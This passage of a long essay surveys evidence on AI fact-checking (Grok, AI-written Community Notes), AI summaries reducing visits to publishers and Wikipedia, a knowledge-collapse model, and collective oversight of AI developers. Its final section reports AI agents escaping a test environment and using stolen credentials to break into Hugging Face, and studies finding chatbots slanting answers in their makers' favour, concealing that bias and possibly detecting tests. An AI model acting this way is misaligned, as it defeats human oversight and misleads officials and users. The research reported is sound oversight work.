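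In that experiment, Ruth and Owen could each have consulted the bot they preferred and usually received the same verdict. The left bot correctly identified 88 to 91 per cent of the true headlines and the right bot 80 to 86 per cent, and their results on false headlines were even closer. This agreement depended on the researchers instructing both bots to include fact-checking organisations such as Snopes among their sources where possible. A company selling a partisan chatbot would have no reason to adopt that rule.

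Even with that rule, a small gap in trust opened between liberals and conservatives. Before the fact-checks, the two groups did not differ significantly in their trust in true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press. After a chosen bot had correctly confirmed the headlines, both groups trusted them more, but conservatives trusted them somewhat less than liberals did. He and colleagues suggest that such differences may partly reflect conservatives' distrust of fact-checking sites like Snopes.

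In a public argument, however, one person can choose the AI that checks another's claim. If Owen tags Grok under Ruth's post, Ruth gets a verdict from an AI that her opponent picked. She did not agree to accept its verdict, and she could ask Perplexity, which will agree with Grok only some of the time.

### How Community Notes looks for agreement between opponents

X has another system for checking posts, and its designers built acceptance by both sides into the rules. In Community Notes, users write short notes with sources to correct or add context to a post. Other users rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and X displays it under the post only if it gets support from people who usually disagree. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, describe the method, which statisticians call matrix factorisation. In simplified form, the system predicts each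 rating like this:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

The system estimates all of these numbers from the ratings alone, and users don't declare a party. If two people have rated many notes in opposite ways, the system gives them opposite leanings, which in practice closely match the political left and right. A note that only one side likes gets a strong leaning, which explains most of its good ratings. Its helpfulness score reflects only the support that the leaning doesn't explain, and X displays the note only if that score passes a threshold.

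Suppose that 900 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning people rate two notes. Leaving aside an adjustment that holds down the scores of notes with few ratings, the result would look roughly like this:

| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | Simple vote | Expected support from a rater in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 82% | 50% |
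| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Note A would win a simple vote because more people from the left turned up. Community Notes would favour Note B.

An opponent's approval is stronger evidence, for the reason Goldman gives in his argument about agreement. If a note embarrasses a Republican senator, left-leaning raters might approve it 90 per cent of the time when it is accurate and 60 per cent when it is not, so one approval from them multiplies the odds that it is accurate by only 1.5. Right-leaning raters might approve it 50 per cent of the time when it is accurate and 10 per cent when it is not. One approval from them multiplies the odds by 5, because they had a motive to reject the note.

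Under this rule, a correct note that one side will not approve will never appear, and a mistake that both sides share can pass. Community Notes is also slow and covers few posts. Wack and Warren took a 10 per cent sample of posts from January and February 2026 in which people asked Grok to check something, which gave them 47,899 queries, and then checked whether the questioned posts had Community Notes. In their final sample of 29,294 questioned posts, 84.4 per cent had received no note, and only 3.3 per cent had one on display. Displayed notes typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, whereas Grok typically answered in 59 seconds.

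Community Notes also cannot confirm that a questioned post is accurate, because X's rules allow it to show only notes that flag a post as misleading. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming questioned posts, and raters marked these "helpful" more often than notes that called a post misleading, but X displayed none of them. Grok, by contrast, may publicly confirm that Ruth is right when Owen doubts an accurate post of hers. When Grok gave a clear verdict on a questioned post, it judged the post true 51.4 per cent of the time. Some of these verdicts will be wrong, but they suggest that people doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones.

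People can also ignore the rule and share a note without the approval that is supposed to make it credible. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft note that wrongly dated MSNBC's footage of a Boston protest to 2017. The system never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post that is no longer online.

### Notes written by AI

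Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write Community Notes, but people still rate them. The AI systems can write notes quickly, and neither party controls the test the notes must pass. By early January 2026, AI systems were writing about 18 per cent of the notes that raters found helpful, according to the news site Indicator, though people had by then begun to write fewer notes.

Li and Bakker built one of these AI writers and ran it for three months from November 2025. It searched the web and X, decided whether a post needed a note, drafted one and checked its links. It published 1,614 notes, which X labelled as AI-written. The researchers compared these with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. The raters were ordinary contributors, not paid participants, and did not know they were part of a study.

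On average, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found the AI's notes helpful more often than the human ones. Raters also tended to tag the AI's notes as more neutral in language and better sourced. But in the researchers' model, the AI's advantage in helpfulness was about 0.10 among centrist and left-leaning raters and only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones, on a scale where "not helpful" is 0 and "helpful" is 1. Their main model also implies that the most strongly right-leaning raters preferred the human notes. On the whole, the right accepted the AI's notes about as readily as human ones, which is a more modest result than a preference shared across the spectrum, but still useful.

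X displayed 13 per cent of the AI's notes to the public, compared with 18 per cent of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing, because X opened a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, people had written 66 per cent of their notes before the AI's appeared, and the typical human note received more than twice as many ratings as the typical AI note. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher than the human notes, 0.21 against 0.18. A slightly larger share of the AI's notes would also have qualified for display, but that difference could be due to chance.

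This is the best evidence so far that political opponents can approve the same AI-written correction. However, the raters are volunteers, and rating a note "helpful" does not mean that it changed the rater's mind. For example, a right-leaning rater may approve a note correcting a left-wing politician whom she never believed. The system also gives no special weight to the person who wrote the disputed post, who has the most to lose by accepting the correction.

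### Whether a verdict ends the argument

How people use Grok during arguments gives some idea of how they treat its verdicts. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) sorted 41,735 English-language exchanges from the autumn of 2025 into categories, some into more than one. Users sought a fact-check in 21.7 per cent of exchanges, sought support for their own argument in 18.9 per cent, and debated Grok itself in 13.5 per cent. One user, looking for evidence for a view they already held, repeatedly asked Grok for ten more names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19.

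When Grok sided with one person in an argument, others sometimes began arguing with Grok. Some accused it of obeying Musk, and others said left-wing ideology or the mainstream media had captured it. Mei and colleagues saw little sycophancy in these exchanges. Grok often held its position when challenged, though it apologised and changed its answer when it identified a source it had used as biased. Grok is more useful for settling disputes if it doesn't yield to whoever complains most, but many of the people it ruled against evidently did not consider the dispute settled.

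Some people who query an AI are not trying to settle a disagreement. Wack and Warren had an AI model classify the queries in their sample, and it rated 24.4 per cent of them as rhetorical or as containing no question. People can tag Grok under a post just to mock its author, and someone who does this is unlikely to admit publicly that the author was right, even if Grok's answer supports the author.

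Grok may still make arguments less unpleasant. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that they made through Grok, on subjects such as vaccines and election fraud. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 people who wrote their own corrections had received a personal attack, and none of those who used Grok had. The difference is large, even for a small sample. But the Grok group included people who had only asked Grok whether a claim was true, and a question provokes less anger than a contradiction. The study also counted only attacks on the person, so it would have missed any anger directed at Grok. An argument is easier to end without insults, but it may end because one side has lost interest.

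The public setting helps less than it might because few people see the answers. In Mei and colleagues' sample, the post that started a conversation had typically received 39,304 views, while half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer after two days. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) also found small audiences in *Asking Grok*, their study of 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025. In their sample, 76.8 per cent of users had called on Grok only once, so most disputants had little experience of its record. Ruth and Owen would both see a verdict in their thread, but most readers of Ruth's original post would not.

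People who do see a verdict often have little to check it against. According to Wack and Warren, only 30.4 per cent of Grok's answers named or linked to a source. Another 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no support. If an answer cites only "reports" of a fall in burglaries, Ruth has to accept it on trust, and people who already distrust Grok's owner are the most likely to refuse.

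Wack and Warren state that they did not observe whether users accepted the answers or changed their beliefs. Researchers could test this by recruiting pairs of people who disagree about a checkable fact and showing both the same AI verdict. They could ask the person it contradicts whether they accept it, then question both again some weeks later. In some pairs the two would choose the AI together before hearing its answer, and in others one of them would choose it alone, as happens on X. The comparison would show whether people accept an unfavorable verdict more readily when they helped choose the AI.

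## Effects on the institutions that find and check facts

Grok can only tell a user whether burglaries fell if somebody has counted them. AI intermediaries rely on police statisticians, reporters, Wikipedia editors and volunteer fact-checkers. These people need the public to believe them, and many also need readers, income or new volunteers. Those who expect AI to erode a society's ability to resolve factual disagreement fear that its use will take these away. The sceptics Simon and Altay wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet shown this happening.

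### What surveys of trust measure

A survey can measure whether people trust the news, but not whether the news deserves their trust. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's analysis of this distinction. She holds that trust is valuable when people place it in those who deserve it and harmful when they misplace it. If half the readers of a town's newspaper stop believing it, a survey will show the same drop in trust whether the paper has started inventing quotations or is as careful as ever and a politician has called it fake. The town benefits from the drop in the first case, but loses a way of settling disputes in the second.

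The best-known survey of this kind is the Digital News Report, which the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford publishes every year. For the 2026 edition, almost 100,000 people in 48 markets answered questions online in January and February. According to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 37 per cent said they trust most news most of the time, the lowest share since the institute began measuring trust in 2015. Trust fell in 29 of the 48 markets. In the United States it fell by five points to 25 per cent, and among Americans on the political right it was 15 per cent.

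Trust began to decline before chatbots became popular. It had slipped to 40 per cent by early 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, and stayed there for the next two years while chatbots spread. In the United States, trust fell in 2026, a year when the use of chatbots for news did not rise there. The researchers point to political turmoil, politicians' attacks on journalists and a wider loss of faith in institutions. A yearly survey cannot separate these causes from one another or from AI, so it cannot show that AI lowered trust.

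People were also rating news in general. In the five countries where this trust fell most, trust in individual news organisations changed much less. Someone who gets more of her news from TikTok may trust "the news" less because of what she sees there, but trust her newspaper as much as before. Chatbots could lower trust in news in general in the same way, since only 20 per cent of people trust the news that chatbots provide.

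The share of people who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a year, though only 1 per cent call AI their main source. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 44 per cent of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent of non-users. People who trust chatbots are more likely to start using them, so this gap doesn't show that using a chatbot makes people trust it.

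The survey also asked how often people click through to the original news source. The answers look very different depending on whom one counts:

| Where people got the news | Share of its news users who always or often click through | Share of all respondents, in 27 markets |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 42% | 4% |
| Search engines | 44% | 19% |
| Social media | 36% | 17% |

The 4 per cent figure is low mainly because few people use chatbots for news. The first column is more relevant to what happens when someone switches from a search engine to a chatbot, and it suggests publishers would lose few visits. But people may misremember how often they click, or give the answer that sounds responsible. Chatbot news users are also more interested in news than most people, so people who adopt chatbots later may click less.

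### Readers

Records of what people do are less reassuring. In a Pew Research Center study described by Fortune (2025), 8 per cent of Google users who saw an AI summary clicked on an ordinary link, half the rate among those who saw no summary. However, Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question than others, and people might have clicked less on those kinds even without a summary.

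*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension on their desktop computers for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed Google's AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group saw Google as usual. A third group was given Google's conversational AI search, though many of its members dropped out or bypassed the extension.

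Google produced a summary for about 42 per cent of searches. On those searches, people clicked on ordinary results 0.61 times per search when the extension hid the summary and 0.38 times when it did not, so the summary cut clicks by 38 per cent. On the remaining searches the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. People who saw summaries didn't make up for the lost clicks by searching more often. They also rated their searches no better than people without summaries did, which weakens the argument that a better service justifies publishers' losses.

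A newspaper may lose less than 38 per cent, because the experiment covered all kinds of websites and Google leaves summaries off most searches for breaking news. Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 sites fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat cited by the Reuters Institute. Other changes at Google and declining interest in news could account for some of that drop.

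Wikipedia is a useful case because readership figures for each article are public. Google introduced its AI search summaries in the United States in March 2024, five months before countries such as Japan and Brazil. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this gap to compare 52,262 English articles with the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. They estimated that the summaries cut visits to the English articles by about 15 per cent. The loss was largest for articles on culture and much smaller for science and technology, perhaps because a short answer is more often enough for someone looking up an actor than for someone looking up a scientific topic.

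The 15 per cent figure depends heavily on how one compares the languages. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared absolute numbers of views, and because English articles have far more views, the same percentage fall is a larger number in English. By their own averages, views fell by about 17 per cent in English and about 13 per cent in the other four languages combined. If views would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage everywhere, the summaries account for a loss of only about 4 per cent. Google was also showing the summaries only in the United States, and until mid-May only on some searches, so many readers of English Wikipedia never saw one. The smaller estimate seems more plausible for that period, though summaries have since become much more common.

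Publishers have feared intermediaries before and been wrong. When Google News closed in Spain in 2014, visits to Spanish publishers fell, which suggests that it had been sending them readers. AI summaries differ because they often contain the answer, so readers may not need to visit the publisher. Agarwal and Sen's experiment is the best evidence that this reduces visits to publishers, and it partly answers Simon and Altay. But none of these studies measured whether the lost visits reduced publishers' income or the number of reporters they employ. In the 20 countries where the Reuters Institute tracks payment for online news, the share of people who pay was unchanged at 17 per cent.

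### Volunteers

Some institutions depend more on unpaid work than on income. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites research that attributes a fall in activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, to people asking AI instead. It also cites a study that found people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Mistakes can then go unnoticed, because editors have to visit an article to find them.

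Community Notes may have lost volunteers to Grok. X began letting users call on Grok in early March 2025. Indicator reports that two researchers, Zhou and Hou, used data from the previous three months to project participation without this feature. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of contributors, requests for notes, notes written and ratings all fell significantly below that projection. Renault and colleagues saw a similar fall in proposed notes. They speculated that people were using AI as a substitute, but said their paper did not provide evidence of cause.

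The decline has several other possible causes. Submissions had begun to fall in February, before the launch. That same month, Elon Musk said without evidence that foreign governments were gaming the system. X attributed the decline to natural swings in the news after a year full of elections. Volunteers may also have grown tired, since roughly 90 per cent of notes never appear in public, according to Indicator. A projection from three months of data can't rule out these causes, especially when those months included the aftermath of an American presidential election.

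Grok may also be answering questions about posts that volunteers would never have checked. Wack and Warren counted about thirty Grok answers for every questioned post that displayed a note, and Bobek and colleagues found little overlap between the posts that people ask Grok about and those that receive notes. If so, people want more posts checked than volunteers can handle, and Grok checks some of the rest. But the same figures would appear if volunteers had stopped writing notes on posts that Grok had already answered questions about. X could test which explanation is right by switching Grok off for a random selection of posts and counting the notes that people then write.

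AI now writes some of the notes, so a loss of human writers may matter less. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) argues that AI writers complement human ones by making the system faster and getting more helpful notes displayed. But the system still needs people to rate the notes, and Zhou and Hou found that ratings declined too.

### When fakes make a trusted newspaper more valuable

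AI can also send readers back to the institutions that check facts. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily, in February and March 2025. About 17,000 readers of the paper, most of them subscribers, took one of two short picture quizzes. In one, they tried to pick out the AI-made image in each of three pairs. In the other, they tried to identify where photographs had been taken. Readers answered 28 per cent of the questions correctly in the AI quiz and 88 per cent in the other.

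Those who took the AI quiz became more worried about misinformation and trusted every news source slightly less, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Yet over the next three days they visited the newspaper's pages 2.5 per cent more than the other group did. Five months later, the share who still subscribed was 1.1 percentage points higher than in the other group, and about a third fewer had cancelled.

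Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Fakes make every source less reliable, but a careful newspaper can catch some of them, so its reliability falls less than its rivals' does. Readers trust it less than before but have more reason to choose it. This is also a reason for caution about the Reuters Institute's figures, since a survey of these readers would have recorded falling trust just as they began to use the newspaper more.

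The experiment tested one newspaper with loyal readers, and only those who already read it heavily visited more. In February 2026 the researchers gave the quiz to a different group of 1,683 people and found no effect on their concern about misinformation, possibly because most people had by then learned how good the fakes were. More importantly, the quiz was about fabricated pictures, not AI intermediaries. A reader who doubts a photograph may go to a newspaper to check it, but one who wants to know if burglaries fell may get the answer from a chatbot and have no reason to visit the newspaper.

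### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how AI could benefit each person who uses it while reducing what everyone knows. In terms of Ruth and her neighbours, it works like this:

1. A good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everyone, such as how burglars choose houses. Context-specific knowledge concerns one person, such as which of Ruth's windows is easiest to force.
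2. When Ruth looks into burglary herself, she learns about her own house and also adds a little to general knowledge, perhaps by posting what she found on a neighbourhood forum. She does the work for the sake of her own house and doesn't take the benefit to others into account.
3. An AI system then offers good advice about her house. She puts in less effort and is better off.
4. Her neighbours do the same, so fewer people post on the forum. Burglars change their methods, old posts go out of date, and the shared stock of knowledge shrinks.
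5. Advice about one's own house is worth less to people who understand less about burglary. Effort therefore pays even less than before, people cut it again, and the stock shrinks further.

The model measures the stock by its precision, which is higher when the community's best estimate is less uncertain. From one period to the next, it changes like this:

next stock = 1 ÷ (change in the world + 1 ÷ (current stock + new contributions))

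Suppose the stock is 5, people contribute another 5 in each period, and the term for change in the world is 0.1. The stock in the next period is then 1 ÷ (0.1 + 1/(5 + 5)), which is 5 again, so contributions exactly replace what goes out of date. If AI leads people to contribute only 2.5, the stock falls to about 4.3 in the next period and eventually settles at about 3.9. This example holds contributions at 2.5, but in the full model they keep falling because of step 5.

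How far the decline goes depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. At an elasticity of 4, a 10 per cent fall in the reward reduces effort by about a third. Below 4, the stock of general knowledge settles at a lower level but does not disappear. Above 4, a community whose stock falls below a tipping point eventually loses all of it. More accurate AI advice raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy every community eventually loses all its general knowledge. Under fairly general conditions, raising accuracy past some level therefore reduces people's long-run welfare, even though each person benefits at the time.

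The results depend most on the assumption in step 2 that people produce shared knowledge as a by-product of solving their own problems, and that nothing replaces it when AI solves those problems for them. Acemoglu and colleagues show that their results hold if people can partly separate learning for their own problems from learning that adds to shared knowledge, but not if they can separate the two completely. Total collapse also requires that context-specific knowledge be worthless without general knowledge, and that the elasticity exceed 4.

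This by-product assumption fits Stack Overflow, where a programmer who has fixed her own problem may write up the solution for others. It fits newspapers poorly, because a reporter examines police figures as part of her job rather than to make a personal decision. She could still lose that job if AI reduces her newspaper's income, but the model doesn't cover that. The harm it predicts therefore applies more directly to volunteers and ordinary users than to professional fact-finders.

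*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises the model for relying on an elasticity that nobody has measured and for assuming that AI cannot produce general knowledge. The second assumption no longer holds in mathematics, where AI proofs now add to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues find that if AI supplies some general knowledge, the stock never falls to zero, but better personal advice still reduces it. The assumption is more reasonable for local facts, such as how many burglaries go unreported in Ruth's city.

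Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model replaces the whole population in every period. Real communities have older members who learned before AI arrived and can pass on what they know. Their teaching would slow a collapse, and Robbins thinks including it in the model would change the paper's main results about stability. It would help less with knowledge that goes out of date quickly, such as the methods burglars are using this year.

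According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, the model implies that governments should suspend AI agents until the stock of knowledge recovers, then permanently cap the accuracy of their advice. That would mean deliberately giving people worse advice, including about their health, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls it politically infeasible. But in the model, better ways of collecting and sharing what people learn always raise welfare and make collapse less likely. The critics recommend much the same thing, so the two sides disagree more about how worried to be than about what to do.

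### The case for many human intermediaries

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues against trying to pool knowledge better by having everyone consult a single excellent AI system. It distinguishes the trust experts have in one another's work (internal trust) from the trust the public has in experts (external trust). External trust depends on journalists, campaigners, podcasters and other human intermediaries, who know what their audiences doubt and can explain a finding in terms that make sense to them.

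The paper's main argument is that the designers of an AI fact-checker need people outside the system to argue about its verdicts and find its mistakes. To confirm on their own that the claims it labels false really are false, the designers would need a reliable way of identifying false claims, which is what they were trying to build. Following expert consensus helps only in part, because experts often disagree on the questions that divide the public, and a consensus can change. If AI drives the outside fact-checkers out of business, it also removes the best check on its own errors.

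A newspaper's fact-checking desk has the same circularity problem, so the problem isn't specific to AI. Designers can also avoid it when later events settle a question, as in Goldman's eclipse example. The argument is stronger against relying on any single checker, human or AI, that has no rivals looking for its mistakes.

The paper acknowledges in its discussion of free speech that human rivalry has its own failures, citing Dan Williams's argument that people can gain attention and status by giving others clever reasons for false beliefs. A partisan broadcaster is a human intermediary too. Protecting rivalry between outlets therefore can't mean protecting every existing outlet, and the rivalry works only if audiences sometimes leave outlets that keep getting things wrong.

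*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers some formal support for having many intermediaries, though it doesn't show that they must be human. In the paper's model, systems that each collect information on one topic or from one community improve learning in every setting considered. Replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

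AI and people could also divide the work of fact-checking. In *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, Glauser (2026) interviews the marketing researcher Cameron Martel, who suggests that AI handle familiar myths and pass breaking news and hard cases to human fact-checkers. Users could then rate the AI's checks. Martel doubts that social media companies currently want to invest in this.

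### Paying for the facts

If AI companies profit from facts that others gathered, they could share the proceeds. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest dividing advertising revenue according to how much each source contributed to an answer. One method is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which is the amount a source adds when it joins those already included, averaged over every possible order of joining.

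Suppose an answer about crime uses a newspaper's report and a household survey, and earns 12 cents. It would have earned 6 cents with only the report and 3 cents with only the survey. The newspaper adds 6 cents if it is counted first and 9 if it is counted second, so it receives the average, 7.5 cents. The survey adds 3 or 6 cents, so it receives 4.5.

The formula underpays original reporting when other sites copy it. If another website rewrites the newspaper's report, either version alone may be enough for an answer worth 12 cents, in which case the formula gives each site 6 cents. With eleven such copies, the newspaper that sent a reporter would receive 1 cent. A fair scheme would therefore need records of who first established each fact.

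Competition authorities in the United Kingdom have suggested that publishers should be able to opt out of AI summaries, and publishers have complained about the summaries to European regulators. A right to opt out would give publishers bargaining power. It would most help those with information that nobody else has, because a newspaper that opts out alone may lose its place in the summary to a rival that covered the same story.

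Neither approach would do much for Wikipedia's editors or the writers of Community Notes, who are unpaid. Payment by use would also favour subjects that many people ask about. A reporter who checks the police department's figures every year and finds no errors gives AI systems little to quote, even if the department is careful partly because it knows she will look. Her newspaper would still have to fund that work another way, such as through subscriptions, donations or public money.

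## What this means for collective oversight of AI

Researchers can check a police department's crime figures by surveying households. Outsiders find it much harder to check an AI company's account of its own systems, because most of the evidence is on the company's computers. This hinders collective oversight of AI, in which the public, the press, lawmakers, regulators and outside evaluators together check what AI developers and their systems do. Yang and colleagues suggest that humanity's ability to handle risks from AI may depend on how well its institutions withstand damage of this kind.

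The worry about oversight runs as follows:

1. To oversee AI, a society needs shared facts about what AI systems can do and have done.
2. Developers hold most of those facts, so everyone else depends on them and on a few outside evaluators.
3. Citizens, reporters and officials increasingly learn these facts through AI systems made by the same developers.
4. So the developers partly control the evidence that others use to oversee them.

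### How far the premises hold

People can regulate things they disagree about. Lawmakers who can't agree on how dangerous a model is may still agree that its developer must show it is safe before releasing it. But someone has to judge whether the developer has shown this, and a rule for models with a certain ability is useless without an accepted way to find out which models have it. Overseers therefore need less agreement than the first premise implies. They can disagree about many facts if supporters and opponents of regulation accept the same procedure for settling the facts the rules depend on.

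The second premise is well supported. Developers know how they trained a model and what went wrong, and they can test it for months before anyone else sees it. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, mostly has to work with what companies release or choose to show it. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is based on public models. Developers' staff also write some of the research on whether people should trust AI. Marchal and colleagues, who proposed the audit trails and public logs of retractions, work at Google DeepMind and Google Research. That doesn't make their proposals wrong, and several of the proposals would constrain their employer.

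Some facts about AI risks do become public. Chan (2026) reports for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A developer would struggle to keep such an event secret because the victim can examine its own servers. But if a developer notices a dangerous ability during testing and tells nobody, there may be no victim and nothing for outsiders to find.

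Depending on AI developers for information need not defeat oversight, since regulated industries have always informed their regulators. Drug companies run most of the trials of their own medicines, and this works tolerably well because regulators can demand the data, inspect the factories and refuse approval, and because other scientists can run their own trials. Even then, sponsorship seems to matter, as the cancer drug studies that Goldman cites suggest. But AI regulators mostly lack the powers that drug regulators have. American state laws on advanced AI chiefly require developers to disclose things, and regulators can do less with a disclosure if they can't keep the product off the market.

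The comparison also leaves out the third premise. Google develops Gemini and also puts AI summaries above its search results, including results for searches about Gemini, whereas a drug company doesn't usually run the service patients use to look up side effects. It is unclear how many overseers learn about AI companies this way, because the Reuters Institute's survey of chatbot use covers the general public and news of every kind. The premise is a reasonable guess about reporters and officials, but there is little direct evidence for it.

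Officials could skip the chatbot and read what developers publish. This helps because everyone reads the same text, and a false statement stays on record for critics to find. But Google DeepMind's safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon is 217 pages long, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), and a busy official may well ask an AI system to summarise it. The developer also decides what to include in such a report and when to publish it. Fortune (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and limits. At a summit in Seoul a year earlier, the company had promised to disclose such information.

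### Whether chatbots favour their makers

If chatbots discussed their makers as candidly as they discuss anyone else, the third premise would be harmless. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether they do, using 206 news stories that reflected badly on one of seven AI companies. They gave the stories to 21 models, three from each company, with 25 kinds of prompt, including ones that asked whether the article was correct or how it reflected on the company or its chief executive. AI judges rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable its language, content and completeness were to the company. Finke and Casper had published their hypotheses and methods in advance, which stopped them from choosing the analysis that gave the most striking result.

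Some companies' scandals are worse than others', and some models are kinder to everyone, so raw averages would mislead. Finke and Casper allowed for both, and for differences between prompts and between judges. They then estimated how much more favourably each company's models treated stories about that company than stories about its rivals. On their scale, 1 would mean that a company's models were always entirely favourable to it and entirely unfavourable to its rivals, and 0 means no difference. The last column converts their estimates to points on the judges' scale:

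| Developer | Estimated favouritism | In points on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.59 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.33 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | +0.19 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.14 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | +0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.04 |

Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the first four results. For the last three companies, the researchers found no evidence of favouritism.

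In an example about regulation, Finke and Casper showed DeepSeek's V4 Pro an article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model said it was not, describing the accusation as a competitor's unsubstantiated claim and adding that OpenAI itself faced lawsuits over data. Finke and Casper picked this answer because it was unusually favourable to DeepSeek, but a sensible person might have written it. A user who sees one such answer has no way to know that the same model is harder on other companies.

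Finke and Casper could not tell why some models do this. A company might intend it, or might cause it unintentionally by training a model on its employees' writing, which probably speaks well of the company. The model might also have developed the tendency by itself. The cause matters a good deal for deciding whom to blame, but much less for how a slanted answer affects an official who reads it.

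At all four companies, the newest model tested showed the least favouritism. Newer models may be less biased, or they may be better at detecting tests. At least 23 answers from two Claude models raised the possibility that the question was a test, all about stories that broke after the models' training data ended. One suggested that the user was checking whether the model would accept invented documents that made Anthropic look bad. This complicates oversight, because the incidents that officials most need to understand are often recent. A model that can search the web should be able to confirm that they happened, however.

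The experiment probably did not capture the more serious form of the problem. Its prompts included the story, so the models could only make something the user already knew look better or worse. An official who asks a chatbot for a company's safety record, without knowing of any scandal, relies on the chatbot to mention one.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested AI forecasts using sets of prompts that were identical except for the company named. In one set, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, though the question was otherwise the same. Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected the estimate. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against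 Google. The researchers warn against ranking companies by these results, because they developed most of the tests on Claude and so were more likely to find its faults.

Evaluators often use AI to grade AI. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to score a file of answers that were all written by one model but labelled as the work of different models. Anthropic's agent gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's agent did the opposite on one of two sets. Telling the agents to be fair removed this bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. Hiding the labels may work better. Finke and Casper didn't tell their AI judges which model had written an answer, and they found no sign that the judges favoured their own makers.

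The evidence is fairly good that some chatbots soften bad news about their makers. There is little evidence on whether they get the facts wrong, because neither study counted false statements about checkable facts, such as the date of an incident or the number of people it affected. The studies also did not measure whether the slant changed what readers believed.

Competition offers some protection. Someone who suspects that Grok's answers favour xAI can check them against Gemini's, since Google has no obvious reason to favour xAI. But rival companies share some interests, such as avoiding strict rules for the whole industry, and a second opinion won't help if every chatbot has the same bias. Both studies measured favouritism by comparing one company with another, so neither could have detected a bias towards AI companies in general. Models from different companies also make many of the same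 mistakes.

Developers therefore have some influence over what their overseers read, but it looks modest and is easiest to correct where it concerns a single company. They have more control over what anyone can find out in the first place.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

A current dispute shows what that second kind of control means in practice. AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, Newman, Khan and colleagues describe two views of this. Some observers think it could lead to fully automated research and rapid acceleration that leaves people less able to understand and control AI. Others see a mundane extension of the software tools that researchers have always used.

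Google DeepMind has given evidence for both readings within two months. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its long safety report from October, found that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research "end-to-end". AI was automating some components of the work, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

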